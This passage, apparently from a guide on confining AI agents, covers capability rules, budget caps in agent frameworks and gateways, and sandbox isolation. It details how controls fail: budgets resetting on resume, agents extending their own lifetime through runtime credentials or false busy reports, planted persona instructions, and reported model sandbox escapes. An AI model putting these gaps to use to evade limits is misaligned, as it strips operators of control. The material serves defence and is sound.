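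### Agent libOS's rule for agents that change

Agent libOS checks operations as they happen instead of checking a program's type in advance. Zhang builds it around one invariant. Let *A* be everything the model can see and ask for, *C* its authority over resources that already exist or lie outside the runtime, and *M* the task ceiling described earlier. Then

*A grows ⇏ C grows*, and *A grows ⇏ M loosens*,

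where ⇏ means "does not imply". The agent may learn to ask for more, but this alone never lets it affect more. The same principle covers where data may go.

For a long-running agent that maintains the billing repository, the rule works like this:

| Change | What the agent can newly ask for | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| It loads a skill for publishing releases | A push tool that it couldn't see before | It needs a capability for the push itself |
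| It writes a tool in TypeScript | A new operation of its own design | The tool can reach the runtime only through one entry point, which leads to the ordinary checks |
| It starts a child process | Work by a second agent with its own memory and tools | The child's capabilities can be no wider than its parent's |
| Its state becomes a saved image | New agents that start with the same prompt and tools | The image can list the access it needs, but the list grants nothing |

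Data keeps its sensitivity labels when it passes to a child, so an agent can't use a child to make a secret look public.

There are two exceptions for newly created resources. When an agent creates an object in the runtime's memory, it may receive a handle to that object, because otherwise the agent couldn't use its own work. And if the host has accepted an image package that comes with starting files, the runtime can copy those files into a new private workspace and grant the file access that the package specifies, but only to the copy. The billing agent could therefore start with a private copy of some sample invoices without gaining access to the company's real ones.

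The host can also deliberately widen an agent's authority. If the operator writes no task ceiling, Agent libOS records the agent's starting permissions, but this record doesn't limit what the host can grant later. An operator who wants a fixed limit has to write a task ceiling.

In supervised jobs, the current version of Agent libOS is stricter than the invariant requires. An agent may load a skill, but only if the model's reply contains no other action. Any other change to its tools, image or providers stops the job until a person looks at it. For unattended work, Agent libOS therefore comes closer to banning agents from changing their own tools than its general design suggests.

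Agent libOS lets agents write tools in TypeScript, a widely used language, but Zhang does not claim that its checks fully confine arbitrary TypeScript. L3M rejects more before a program runs, but the agent has to write an unusual form of Lean.

Typed languages may be less of a burden than this suggests. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe TACIT, which makes agents write their actions in Scala, a general-purpose language. They found no significant loss in task performance. *LACUNA* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual pieces of code. When the model writes code to fill a gap in a program, it can use only the capabilities available at that point, and the compiler rejects code that uses any others.

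### Personas and other text that agents obey

A persona in L3M is a role, such as "reviewer", that several agents can share. Its three text files hold working instructions, a personality and lasting memories. These files come first in the system prompt of every agent that takes the role, so they influence the model more than anything else it reads.

An agent may edit its own copy, but only a person can publish changes to the shared version. Only the three text files are copied when a person publishes, so the programs an agent has written stay with that agent.

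Eisenach and colleagues describe how a persona might improve under this rule. A supervising agent reads two reviewers' logs, summarises them with a program and proposes new text. A person reads the changes and publishes them, and each reviewer can then update its copy. Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from this process.

The text can't widen any agent's grant, but a bad sentence in it can lead every agent that reads it to misuse the grants it already has. If 20 agents share a persona and each may push to a different repository, one planted instruction could damage all 20. Prompts should therefore be managed like code, with a named owner, a review of each change and a way to restore the previous version.

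*Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks on such files with two agent products and four models. Outside content rarely led an agent to overwrite its own trusted instructions, but text already planted in those files could influence the agent across several sessions. Blocking the agent's edits is therefore not enough. Changes made by outsiders, for example through a shared repository, need the same review.

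Tests can't fully replace human approval. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a new rule for itself after its work stalls. The rule stays provisional until replays or further trials show that it helps and makes nothing worse. This is a sensible way to filter for quality without human attention. But a rule that skips certificate checks may well get a stalled job moving again, and it will pass the trials unless one of them measures security. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) combines tests and human approval for changes to the harness, requiring sandboxed trials, fixed regression tests, written reasons and a person's sign-off.

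### Permitted actions can combine

Risk can grow even when each agent's authority is fixed, because agents can combine what they are allowed to do. If one agent may read salary records and another may post to a public website, together they can publish the salaries, though neither could alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that each cannot reach a forbidden result may reach it by combining their capabilities, so checking each component separately doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents in which each agent is safe on every input but the pair is not.

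An agent with permission to read private source code and to send data to an approved host can send the code there without another agent's help. In L3M, a program that does this can even run without review, because a token limits each of its effects. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M lets a person grant one agent both permissions.

Their answer is to divide the permissions. A private agent can read the source but has no network access, while a researcher has network access but can't read the source. The two communicate only by messages. Let *S* be the source, *E* everything the researcher sends out and *Z* the public information it uses. If the private agent's messages always total exactly *k* bytes, then

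*I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits*,

where *I* measures how much the researcher's output reveals about the source. With 200 bytes, at most 1,600 bits can leak. That is far too little for a code base, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in it six times. The bound also assumes that the agents have no other channel, such as the timing of their messages, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on this traffic.

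The same method can keep planted instructions out. A program gives an untrusted web page to a new agent with no useful permissions and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. The page can still make the answer wrong, but its instructions can't reach the agent that acts on that answer.

Odersky and colleagues point out that ordinary permission rules allow an agent to read a secret in one step and send it away in another. TACIT addresses this inside one program by wrapping secret data in a special type, which the agent may process only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can compare two secret contracts, but it can't write to a file or contact a website. The method depends on somebody marking the right data as secret.

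### The agent may no longer be the one the user approved

Old permissions may also be unsuitable for an agent that has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user has allowed to diagnose a failed test. The agent later saves untrusted output as a general rule and replaces a local test with one that uses the network. It still has its old permissions, but the user never evaluated this version of it.

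They propose that each grant fix two things: a ceiling on the agent's authority and a list of changes that leave the grant valid. No evidence from the session can raise the ceiling, which removes any proposed permissions outside it, like a permission boundary in Amazon's cloud. A grant for the billing agent might stay valid after a new note in memory but not after a switch to another model. If a change that isn't on the list occurs, the host suspends the grant before the next protected action, even when that action is below the ceiling.

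Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's changes to itself can't push its effects beyond the limits users have set. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through a monitor outside the agent's control, and that a tool never does more than the monitor registers as requested. A tool the agent has written or altered could break the second assumption. Zhang and Zhang also say the theorem doesn't show that the agent is still acceptable or that an action serves the user.

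An agent can earn more authority, up to the ceiling, by passing tests. But if it can produce the test results itself, an operator should assume it will eventually hold all the authority the ceiling allows.

### Interpreters and faults in the checker

Giving an agent a general interpreter weakens these limits, just as a shell would undo the upgrade job's tool list. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains that a Python or shell sandbox lets an agent write almost any program but controls only broad things, such as file and network access.

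L3M's ordinary shell tool has no network access, and each call goes to review by default. The confinement argument does not cover its unsandboxed shell. Dispach's protection likewise covers only changes made through its settings tool, so an operator can rely on it only if the agent has no shell.

Compilers need similar care, because building a program can run code before the program itself starts. L3M can give building and running to separate agents, so that the builder can't run what it builds. Eisenach and colleagues note that the build still needs its own sandbox.

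Relying on one checker also concentrates the risk. A bug in an ordinary tool affects the jobs that use it, but if L3M's seal check wrongly admitted one function with direct file access, every agent could write a program to call that function. The provider's second check wouldn't help, because the function would bypass the provider.

Eisenach and colleagues address this kind of concern by stating what each guarantee depends on and keeping the trusted base small. Zhang recommends containers or small virtual machines for components that need stronger isolation. An operator can combine the two by loading and running agent-written programs in a sandbox that holds no keys and has only the access the agent was granted. A fault in the checker would then expose that sandbox, but not the ledger or other agents' credentials.

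## What agent frameworks and model gateways enforce

Few operators will build their own ledger. Most start with an agent framework, a software package that supplies the loop between model and tools, and connect to the model through a provider or a gateway company. Many of these products can stop a job when it reaches a spending limit, but they usually check the total only after a call has finished, and some reset it to zero when the program restarts.

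### Three frameworks compared

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's kit for building Claude Code's loop into other programs. Docker Agent runs agents that an operator defines in a settings file. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adds checks to agents built with other frameworks.

The table describes the Claude Agent SDK as Anthropic documented it in November 2026. The information on Docker Agent comes from Docker's *Budget* as of 24 November 2026, and the information on Microsoft's runtime package comes from Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing* as of 27 April 2026. Microsoft may have changed its package since then.

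| | Claude Agent SDK | Docker Agent | Microsoft's runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | `max_turns`, off by default | `max_iterations`, which offers to continue at the limit | Calls per minute only |
| Money or token cap | `max_budget_usd`, off by default | `max_cost` and `max_tokens`, off by default | None in the tutorial |
| Time cap | None among the loop's limits | `max_time`, which counts working time | A maximum session length, one hour in the example |
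| Tool list | Approves listed tools, but doesn't remove the others | Sets of tools for each agent | A list of allowed or forbidden tools |
| Sub-agents | Their spending counts toward the cap | They share the run's budget | Each agent has its own call rate |
| Counters after a restart | A resumed session gets a fresh budget | Start from zero | The tutorial shows no stored counters |
| Where the check runs | In Claude Code, inside the agent's sandbox | In the program that runs the agent | In Python code inside the application |

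All three products check their limits in the program that runs the agent. This works against an ordinary loop but is weaker against a hijacked agent with a shell, which may be able to stop that program or change its settings.

The same seven questions apply to other frameworks, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and CrewAI. A step cap alone is a poor way to limit spending, as Khan's retry-loop test showed for LangGraph and CrewAI.

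The documented meaning of a limit can also change within weeks. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes `max_turns` as counting only turns with tool calls. The November version counts the final answer too, so a job with ten tool turns needs a limit of eleven to reach its final answer.

### Settings that are easy to misread

In the Claude Agent SDK, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that run without asking for approval. Unlisted tools stay available, and a separate setting, the permission mode, decides what happens when the model calls one. For unattended work, Anthropic offers the `dontAsk` mode, which refuses any tool the operator hasn't approved in advance. The upgrade job needs this mode. Another setting, `disallowed_tools`, blocks a tool whatever the other settings allow.

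Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a sub-agent defined without a tool list inherits every tool available to sub-agents. Claude can also start a built-in general-purpose sub-agent even when the operator has defined none, so the upgrade job's operator should block the `Agent` tool, which starts sub-agents.

If a job needs sub-agents, the operator can limit how deeply they nest, how many run at once and how much they spend in total. In an example from Anthropic, sub-agents cannot nest, at most five can run at once, and total spending is capped at $5. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude Code refuses to start more sub-agents and stops those still running in the background.

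Claude Code checks spending against the cap after each response. The total can therefore pass the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever running sub-agents spend before they stop. Suppose the cap is $2.00, the main agent has five sub-agents, and each call costs up to $0.28, as in the earlier ledger. If the main agent's response crosses the cap and each sub-agent completes one more call, the total could approach $3.68.

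A spending cap starts over when a session is resumed. According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, earlier spending appears in the reported total but doesn't count toward the new call's cap. A host that sets a $2.00 cap and resumes a failed job three times has allowed $8.00 across the four calls. To prevent this, the host can subtract the reported total from $2.00 and use the remainder as the next cap.

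The `/clear` command starts a new conversation and restarts the budget. An application that forwards customers' messages to the SDK should filter out such commands, or a customer might restart the budget by typing one.

The SDK estimates costs from a bundled price list, so the total can be wrong if prices change or a model isn't on the list. After a crash, the final report may show a cost of zero. If the host copies that zero into its ledger, it puts money the agent has already spent back into the agent's budget. The host should instead treat the cost as unknown and charge the full reservation.

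A host that builds its own ledger by adding up the output counts on the SDK's messages will record too little. The count on each message is only a placeholder from the start of the response, and the real count arrives with the final result.

### Docker Agent's budgets

Docker Agent has the most complete budget settings of the three. An operator can set one budget for the whole run and named budgets for particular agents. A version of the upgrade job with two helpers might use these settings, with models, instructions and tools left out:

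```yaml
budget:
  max_cost: 2.00
  max_time: 30m

budgets:
  helpers:
    max_cost: 0.50

agents:
  root:
  tester:
    budgets: [helpers]
  researcher:
    budgets: [helpers]
```

The tester and the researcher share one $0.50 budget, and all three agents share the $2.00 budget. Docker made the budgets shared because giving each agent a separate copy would let a run multiply its budget by starting more sub-agents, as in the earlier $8.00 example. Calls that compact the context also count, so a compaction loop can't spend outside the budget.

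If an agent refers to a budget name that doesn't exist, Docker Agent rejects the settings before the run starts. But if the operator sets no budget, the run has no limit.

Docker stops the whole run when any budget is empty. If the two helpers use up their $0.50 early, the main agent stops too, even with most of the $2.00 left. With a loan, as in L3M, only the child would run out. Docker's approach is simpler, but exhausting a small named budget can end a job that had enough money to finish.

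Docker Agent checks its limits between turns, so a run can overshoot by the cost of the turn in progress. Docker advises leaving some room below the real maximum. The amount follows from the reservation test. If *M* is the configured cap, Docker Agent starts another turn when *S < M*. Setting

*M = B − c*

turns this into *S + c < B*, which is nearly the same test as a reservation makes for a single call. With a $2.00 budget and calls of at most $0.28, the operator would set `max_cost` to $1.72. If each call then costs $0.15, the agent makes 12 calls and stops at $1.80, exactly as it did with reservations. The equivalence holds only if one agent works at a time and no turn can cost more than *c*.

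Docker Agent's `max_time` adds up only the time that agents spend working, so that a budget doesn't run out while the user is away. This makes sense for a conversation, but a limit on working time can't cap the upgrade job's lifetime. Docker Agent also doesn't interrupt a tool that has already started, so a test that hangs could run indefinitely. The host needs its own timer for elapsed time.

Docker Agent keeps the counters only in memory, so they return to zero after a restart, even if it restores the conversation and its recorded cost. If a server restarts crashed jobs automatically, each restart gives the agent another $2.00 to spend. To prevent this, the host can subtract the recorded cost from the cap and write the lower cap into the settings before it resumes the job.

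Docker Agent's budget checks miss some spending. They don't cover work that Docker Agent passes to another company's agent program, which it calls an external harness. Use of a model without a known price also doesn't count toward `max_cost`. Docker Agent shows a warning but lets the run continue. The operator can enter a price for the model, and should also set `max_tokens`, which doesn't depend on price.

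When a budget runs out, Docker Agent displays a message with the name of the setting to raise, such as `budgets.helpers.max_cost`. This helps the operator, but the message also goes into the conversation's record. An agent that resumes with write access to the settings file could learn from the message which setting to change, so the file belongs outside the agent's sandbox.

### Microsoft's four privilege rings

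Microsoft's runtime sorts agents into four levels, called rings, according to how far the operator trusts them:

| Ring | What an agent needs to enter | What it may do | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, sandbox | Nothing; unknown agents start here | Read and do research | 10 |
| 2, standard | A trust score of at least 0.60 | Take reversible actions, such as writing files | 100 |
| 1, privileged | A score of at least 0.95, and consensus | Take irreversible actions, such as deleting | 1,000 |
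| 0, root | A signed statement from a reliability engineer | Change the runtime's own settings | No limit |

The trust score combines trust, reputation and behaviour. A classifier assigns each action to a ring based on its risk and whether it is reversible. Reading a file belongs to ring 3, while deploying software belongs to ring 1. An enforcer compares the action's ring with the agent's. Separate code then checks the tool's name against a list of allowed or forbidden tools.

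The idea comes from computer processors, where the chip enforces the rings, but Microsoft's rings are Python code in the application. In Microsoft's examples, the application supplies both the score and a flag indicating that consensus exists, so anyone who can modify the application can choose the agent's ring. The rings also can't stop an action that reaches a service without passing through the checks. An operator who wants a hard limit needs to keep agent-written code out of the process and put the credentials behind a gateway.

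The sample settings need work before anyone relies on them. Ring 3 is supposed to have no network access, but its example allows web search, and a search query can carry data out. The ring 1 example allows every tool except `drop_database`, so a tool named `delete_database` would pass the name check.

The call rates have a more basic problem, because they let the most trusted agents take irreversible actions fastest. Anthropic's cleanup agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, a pace far below ring 1's limit of 1,000 calls a minute. The limits also apply to each agent separately, so ten agents in ring 2 can together make 1,000 calls a minute.

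Microsoft's design lets an agent enter a higher ring for up to an hour with a signed approval. The public preview refuses every such request, which is inconvenient but safe, and Microsoft reserves the feature for a paid edition. For an operator who needs it, building a narrow, single-use permission is better than starting the agent in a higher ring.

The runtime also has a kill switch, which ends an agent and tries to reverse its unfinished work. The operator supplies the reversing action for each step, such as closing a pull request that the agent opened. If the reversal fails, a person has to take over. A sent email can't be reversed, so a kill switch can't replace a limit on what the agent may send.

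### Limits at the provider and the gateway

A provider or gateway can count model calls outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't edit the total. Anthropic's Managed Agents service does this for each session. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a research agent with a $0.10 cap that ran 11 tool calls, used about 14 seconds of active time and stopped at $0.12. The service checks the cap between model requests, so the request that crosses it finishes before the agent stops.

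The service then pauses the session and keeps its files. When Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent resumed by itself and finished at $1.83. The cap covers sub-agents, and the service calculates spending from public list prices. If a model has no list price, the service refuses to create the session, which is safer than issuing a warning, as Docker Agent does.

An operator can add a budget only when creating the session, and cannot restore it after removing it. A single request to Anthropic can raise the budget, so the agent must not have access to the key that permits this request. Amounts are in cents, so `"200"` means $2.00.

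Gateway companies apply limits to many jobs at once. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, from an undated preview of its documentation, and Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* describe dollar limits. Microsoft describes two kinds of control for its Azure cloud: token limits that block requests and cost budgets that only send alerts.

| Limit | Alerts or blocks | Period | How late it can be |
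|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents session budget | Pauses the session | One session | One model request |
| Cloudflare spend limit | Blocks, or switches to a cheaper model | A rolling or fixed window | Until running requests finish |
| Fastly budget for a key | Alerts only, or alerts and blocks | One month | Fastly gives no figure |
| Azure token limits | Block | A minute for rates, an hour to a year for totals | Until running requests finish |
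| Azure cost budgets | Alert, and can start a workflow | Follows the billing data | Until the billing data arrives |

A "budget" can thus either block further spending or only send an email. Avilla notes that session budgets work alongside Anthropic's spending limits for workspaces and organisations. Before relying on one of those limits, or on an OpenAI project limit, the operator needs to know whether it blocks spending, what period it covers, and how long after the limit is reached the block takes effect.

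A monthly limit suits a person better than a single job. Fastly's example warns at $300 and blocks at $400 a month for each engineer, with at most 500 requests a minute. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in companies at $150 to $250 per developer per month, so $400 leaves room for ordinary use. But an agent making 500 calls a minute at $0.15 each would spend $75 a minute and use up the month's budget in under six minutes. The accounting agent's loop averaged at least 250 calls a minute, so a limit of 500 might never have stopped it.

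Cloudflare can send further requests to a cheaper model instead of blocking them. This keeps the service available, but the agent keeps spending, so it isn't a hard limit.

Cloudflare can also set a separate budget for each agent, using an `agent_id` label attached to the request. The host should add this label because, as Malhotra argues, callers should not name themselves. When Cloudflare's login service protects the gateway, Cloudflare adds the user's identity itself.

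Each Azure gateway counts tokens separately, so an application with access to three gateways, each with a quota of one million tokens, can use three million. The limits are in tokens for now, but Microsoft says it is working on limits in dollars.

### Why simultaneous requests get through

Cloudflare and Azure record a request's cost only when it finishes, so they have the same race condition as a ledger without reservations. The overspend can be much larger at a gateway that serves many agents. If 50 requests costing up to $0.28 each arrive together when the gateway has recorded $1.95 of a $2.00 limit, total spending can reach $15.95.

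A steady stream has the same effect. If *r* requests arrive each second and the gateway records each cost *t* seconds later, about *rt* requests are missing from the total at any moment. With an average cost of *a*, the gateway notices the limit after an overshoot of roughly

*r × t × a*.

At 500 requests a minute, 30 seconds per response and $0.15 per request, a spending limit that takes effect late can be exceeded by $37.50. The overspending grows with response time, so it is larger for agents that reason for a long time before responding.

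Capping the number of requests in progress bounds the excess. If at most *k* can run at once, total spending can't exceed *M + kc*. To keep spending within $2.00 with five requests at a time, the operator would have to set the gateway's limit to $0.60, which may leave most of the budget unspent. Reservations on the host leave less unspent, and the gateway's limit then serves as a backup if the host's ledger fails.

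### Costs that a model gateway never sees

A model gateway prices the text sent to and from the model, but not what the agent's tools do. For example, Anthropic explains that the setting that directs the Claude Agent SDK to a proxy covers only model requests. A second setting can send other web traffic through the proxy, but the proxy can't price encrypted requests.

If an agent uses a $0.15 model call to start a cloud server that costs $10 an hour, the gateway records only the $0.15, even if the server then runs for a 48-hour weekend and costs another $480. Similarly, if the accounting agent's 15,000 calls went mainly to the company's billing systems, as Churchill's account suggests, a model gateway would have recorded very little of the $50,000.

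Other costs escape in similar ways:

- Paid data services and other APIs charge the operator directly.
- A model call made with a different key may go to a provider that the gateway doesn't watch.
- Storage, backups and scheduled jobs can continue to cost money after the agent has ended.

Azure's gateway can also handle calls to tool servers and between agents, so it can control some of this traffic. Its token limits don't include the price of a server that a tool starts. Azure's cost budgets include cloud charges, but they trigger only after the billing data arrives.

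The host therefore has to price expensive actions before it performs them. For a server, the reservation is

*c = hourly price × longest running time*.

A server that costs $10 an hour and can run for at most 30 minutes needs $5 of budget, so the upgrade job's ledger would reject it. This check works only if the agent has to start servers through a host tool.

### Purchases by agents

The service that moves the money needs to limit purchases. An agent's request to buy a $300 ticket may pass through a model gateway, but the gateway handles it only as a few dozen tokens of text.

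Schrock's draft receipt, with its maximum amount and expiry time, is one model for such a limit, provided the payment service checks the receipt against the shared store.

A spending limit has to apply to the total the agent spends. If a permission allows purchases of up to $500 and the agent can reuse it, ten purchases can cost $5,000. To prevent this, the payment service can make the permission valid for only one purchase, or set aside the price of each purchase from the remaining budget before approving it.

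An expiry date stops new purchases but may not stop later charges. An agent could use a one-day permission to start a $20 monthly subscription, which would cost $240 over a year. The permission should exclude recurring payments unless the job needs them. Listing the permitted sellers also helps, because a hijacked agent could otherwise spend its whole budget at a shop the attacker runs.

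## What sandboxes and hosted runtimes enforce

A model gateway limits what an agent spends on models, but it doesn't control the code the agent runs. A sandbox limits what that code can reach. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the code shares with the host machine, and the operator has to trust everything that is shared.

### Four grades of isolation

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data. Each such request is called a system call. All programs on a machine normally share one kernel, so one flaw in it can let a program bypass every rule the kernel enforces.

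The lightest kind of sandbox runs the agent's process directly on the machine and uses the kernel to block access to certain files and connections. A container gives the process its own view of files, other processes and the network, but its system calls still go to the shared kernel. Google's gVisor adds a program that handles most of a container's system calls itself. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. Amazon's Firecracker is a common way to run one.

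The start-up times below come from *Agent Sandboxing*, a guide to these products, as of July 2026.

| Grade | What the agent's code shares with the machine | What the operator must trust | Start-up time | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | The kernel, and everything the rules don't block | The whole kernel and the rules | Under 10 ms | Shell commands and tool servers on a developer's computer |
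| Container | The kernel | The whole kernel and the container's settings | Under 100 ms | Internal tools that run trusted code |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | gVisor, and the part of the kernel it uses | Under 100 ms | Untrusted code on shared servers, as in claude.ai |
| MicroVM | The hardware | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and its simulated devices | 100–500 ms | Untrusted code from many customers |

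Half a second hardly matters in a 30-minute job, but slower execution might. Anthropic estimates that gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure calculation but can make programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower. *Agent Sandboxing* puts the overhead at only 10% to 30% for work with many system calls. If the upgrade job's tests normally spend ten seconds opening files, that part would take between 100 seconds and 33 minutes by the first estimate, and at most 13 seconds by the second. The operator should time the real tests before choosing.

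A shared kernel is a weakness for agents that run untrusted code. The agent itself may also try to escape the sandbox, as Anthropic reports its own models have sometimes done to complete a task. For unattended jobs that read outsiders' text, gVisor or a microVM is a better choice than a shared kernel. A virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, since its hypervisor can have flaws too.

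A container's strength depends heavily on its settings. The following command adapts Anthropic's hardened example to the upgrade job's tests:

```bash
docker run \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1000:1000 --read-only --network none \
  --memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=100m \
  -v /jobs/17/repo:/workspace:ro \
  -v /jobs/17/repo/src:/workspace/src \
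  -v /jobs/17/repo/tests:/workspace/tests \
  upgrade-image
```

The first two lines of options remove administrator powers, make the container's own files read-only and cut off the network. The third limits memory, processor use and the number of processes. The tests can write only to `src`, `tests` and a temporary folder that disappears with the container. The host leaves `.git` out of the copy it mounts. It also runs the agent's loop and model calls outside the container, so the container needs no network.

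The processor setting limits how fast the container can use processor time, but not the total it uses. With two processors, a five-minute test run can use ten minutes of processor time. The command sets no lifetime, so the host's timer still has to end the container.

### Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime

Sandbox Runtime is the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox. Claude Code applies it only to the shell commands the model runs, while its file tools, web tools, tool servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that a rule hiding a file from shell commands doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it.

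An operator can instead start the whole Claude Code process inside the runtime, which covers those tools too. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running Claude Code in this runtime, in a container or in a virtual machine, because the built-in sandbox alone isn't sufficient. As of 25 November 2026, the standalone runtime was still a beta research preview.

Its protection depends on the operating system. WSL2 is a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

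| | macOS | Linux and WSL2 | Windows without WSL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Seatbelt, which is part of macOS | bubblewrap, a separate package | None; Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox |
| Network | Seatbelt blocks connections that don't go through the runtime's proxy | The process has a private network whose only way out is the proxy | No restriction |
| Protected files | The system checks each write as it happens | The runtime makes a list of protected files when it starts | No protection |

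The runtime blocks writes to certain files in the main project folder, including Git hooks, tool-server settings and shell start-up files, even if the operator allows writes to the whole folder. On Linux, however, this protection doesn't cover anything the agent creates later. If the agent copies a second repository into the project, it can write that repository's hooks, so the host has to inspect or discard new repositories before a trusted program uses them.

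Even when the whole Claude Code process runs inside a sandbox, it needs to write to its own settings folder. The agent could leave a setting there that adds a hook or permission, which would take effect outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code runs. Anthropic advises blocking writes to Claude Code's configuration files. For single jobs, it is simpler to start each one with a fresh settings folder and delete it afterwards.

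The two versions also fail differently. If the standalone runtime finds no settings file, it starts with no network access and only a few writable folders. If the file is invalid, it does not start. The built-in sandbox is off by default. If an operator turns it on but a package it needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless `failIfUnavailable` is true.

A second setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, should be false. Otherwise the model may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and a rule that approves the command also approves the retry. For example, an operator who approved `curl` because the sandbox would contain it would also have approved running it outside the sandbox.

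The built-in sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, shell commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so the operator has to name each one or block whole folders.

An earlier fault affected the strictest setting, an empty list of allowed sites. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the runtime didn't properly enforce its network restriction when the list was empty. Version 0.0.16 fixed this. The upgrade job uses an empty list, so after each sandbox update its operator should confirm that the list still blocks all network access.

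Sandbox Runtime limits files and network access. The host needs other means to cap memory, processor time and lifetime.

### Hosted runtimes

A hosted runtime supplies the machine as well as the sandbox. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, for example, began with microVM sessions of up to eight hours. In August 2026 Amazon added an option for longer work called Instances, which runs agents on Amazon's EC2 virtual servers in the customer's own account (InfoQ, *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

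The lifetimes in the table come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* as of 27 November 2026. Two other AWS pages, *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (as of 1 September) and *Use isolated sessions for agents* (as of May), give the hardware limits and describe what persists, respectively. The default network mode comes from *Protect AgentCore Runtime with VPC*, an undated page by the security company Trend Micro.

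| | AgentCore microVMs | AgentCore Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | One microVM per session | One or more agents on an EC2 server |
| Default lifetime of a machine | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Maximum lifetime of a machine | 8 hours | 14 days |
| Who can extend it | Nobody can reset the timer, but anyone with permission to call the session can start a new machine | The same |
| Idle shutdown | After 15 minutes by default; the operator can choose 1 minute to 8 hours | After 15 minutes by default; the operator can choose 1 minute to 14 days |
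| Processor and memory | At most 2 virtual processors and 8 GB | Depends on the server the operator chooses |
| Network | Public mode by default; a private network is optional | A private network in the customer's account |
| What persists | Nothing on the machine by default; up to 1 GB of files if the operator adds session storage | AWS describes the sessions as persistent |

Other services differ in their isolation. As of July 2026, *Agent Sandboxing* lists Modal as container-based, while Daytona gives each sandbox its own kernel. It rates E2B's isolation as high but opaque, because the provider manages it. According to Anthropic, Docker Sandboxes uses a microVM with its own copy of Docker's background service.

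A sandbox's level of isolation doesn't determine how long it lasts or who can extend it. Before relying on E2B, Modal, Vercel, Cloudflare or Docker for a hard limit, an operator should answer every question in the table from the provider's current documentation. If the service can suspend a sandbox, the operator should also check whether time spent suspended counts toward its lifetime.

### Who can extend a sandbox

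If the key that extends a sandbox is inside it, the agent can keep itself running, so the lifetime isn't a hard cap. This is why "who can extend it" has its own row.

AgentCore's timer starts when the microVM does, and nobody can reset it. It limits only how long each microVM runs, so a job can continue past the limit. After a shutdown, the next call to the same session starts a new microVM with the same settings, and the session remains valid until the operator deletes its runtime. If an operator sets a 30-minute maximum for the upgrade job and a retry script calls the session again after each of the first three shutdowns, the job can run for two hours.

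The agent might be able to make such a call itself. AgentCore gives each virtual machine temporary credentials for a role in the customer's account, and AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the machine can obtain them. If the role includes permission to call the agent's own runtime or change its settings, the agent can extend its own lifetime.

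AWS advises giving the runtime's role no more privileges than the people or programs that can call the runtime. A lifetime cap needs a stricter rule, because a role with the same privileges as its caller can also call the runtime. The role should have no permission to call, change or create runtimes. Before each call, the host should check the job's saved deadline, which doesn't change when a new machine starts.

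Idle shutdown is weaker still, because code in the agent's program can report that it is busy with a background task, and AgentCore then counts the session as active. This prevents a shutdown during a long build, but a stuck or hijacked agent could keep reporting that it is busy until the machine reaches its maximum lifetime. Idle shutdown saves money when agents report their status accurately, but it shouldn't serve as a safety limit.

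For the upgrade job, the operator would set `maxLifetime` to 1,800 seconds, because the default would let the machine run 16 times longer than the job needs. Shutdown can take another 15 seconds, so the gateway should stop accepting calls at the deadline. AgentCore can also run single shell commands with their own time limit. The default limit is five minutes, which suits `run_tests`.

A running session keeps the version of the agent's code it started with, so to fix a security flaw, the operator has to install the new version and end the old sessions.

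AWS leaves the operator's software to limit how many sessions each user can start. The default quota for a whole account is 5,000 active sessions in two US regions and 2,500 elsewhere. With a cap of two processors per session, 5,000 sessions could still use 10,000 processors, so the host has to track the total across sessions, as it does with spending.

With the Instances option, up to 20 agents can share a session. Agents in the same session also share a machine, so those with different grants should have separate sessions.

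### What the sandbox does for the upgrade job

The container settings above would stop or limit some failures of the upgrade job and leave others to the rest of the runtime:

| What goes wrong | What the sandbox does | What else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A test tries to change the Makefile | The read-only mount refuses the write | Nothing |
| A test tries to send source code to a website | The container has no network | Nothing |
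| A test loops forever | It gets at most two processors | The five-minute timer |
| A test uses too much memory or starts too many processes | The container's caps apply | Nothing |
| The agent keeps making model calls | Nothing | The ledger, which refuses calls beyond $2.00 |
| The agent pushes code with a hidden fault | Nothing, because the push is a permitted tool outside the sandbox | The reviewer |
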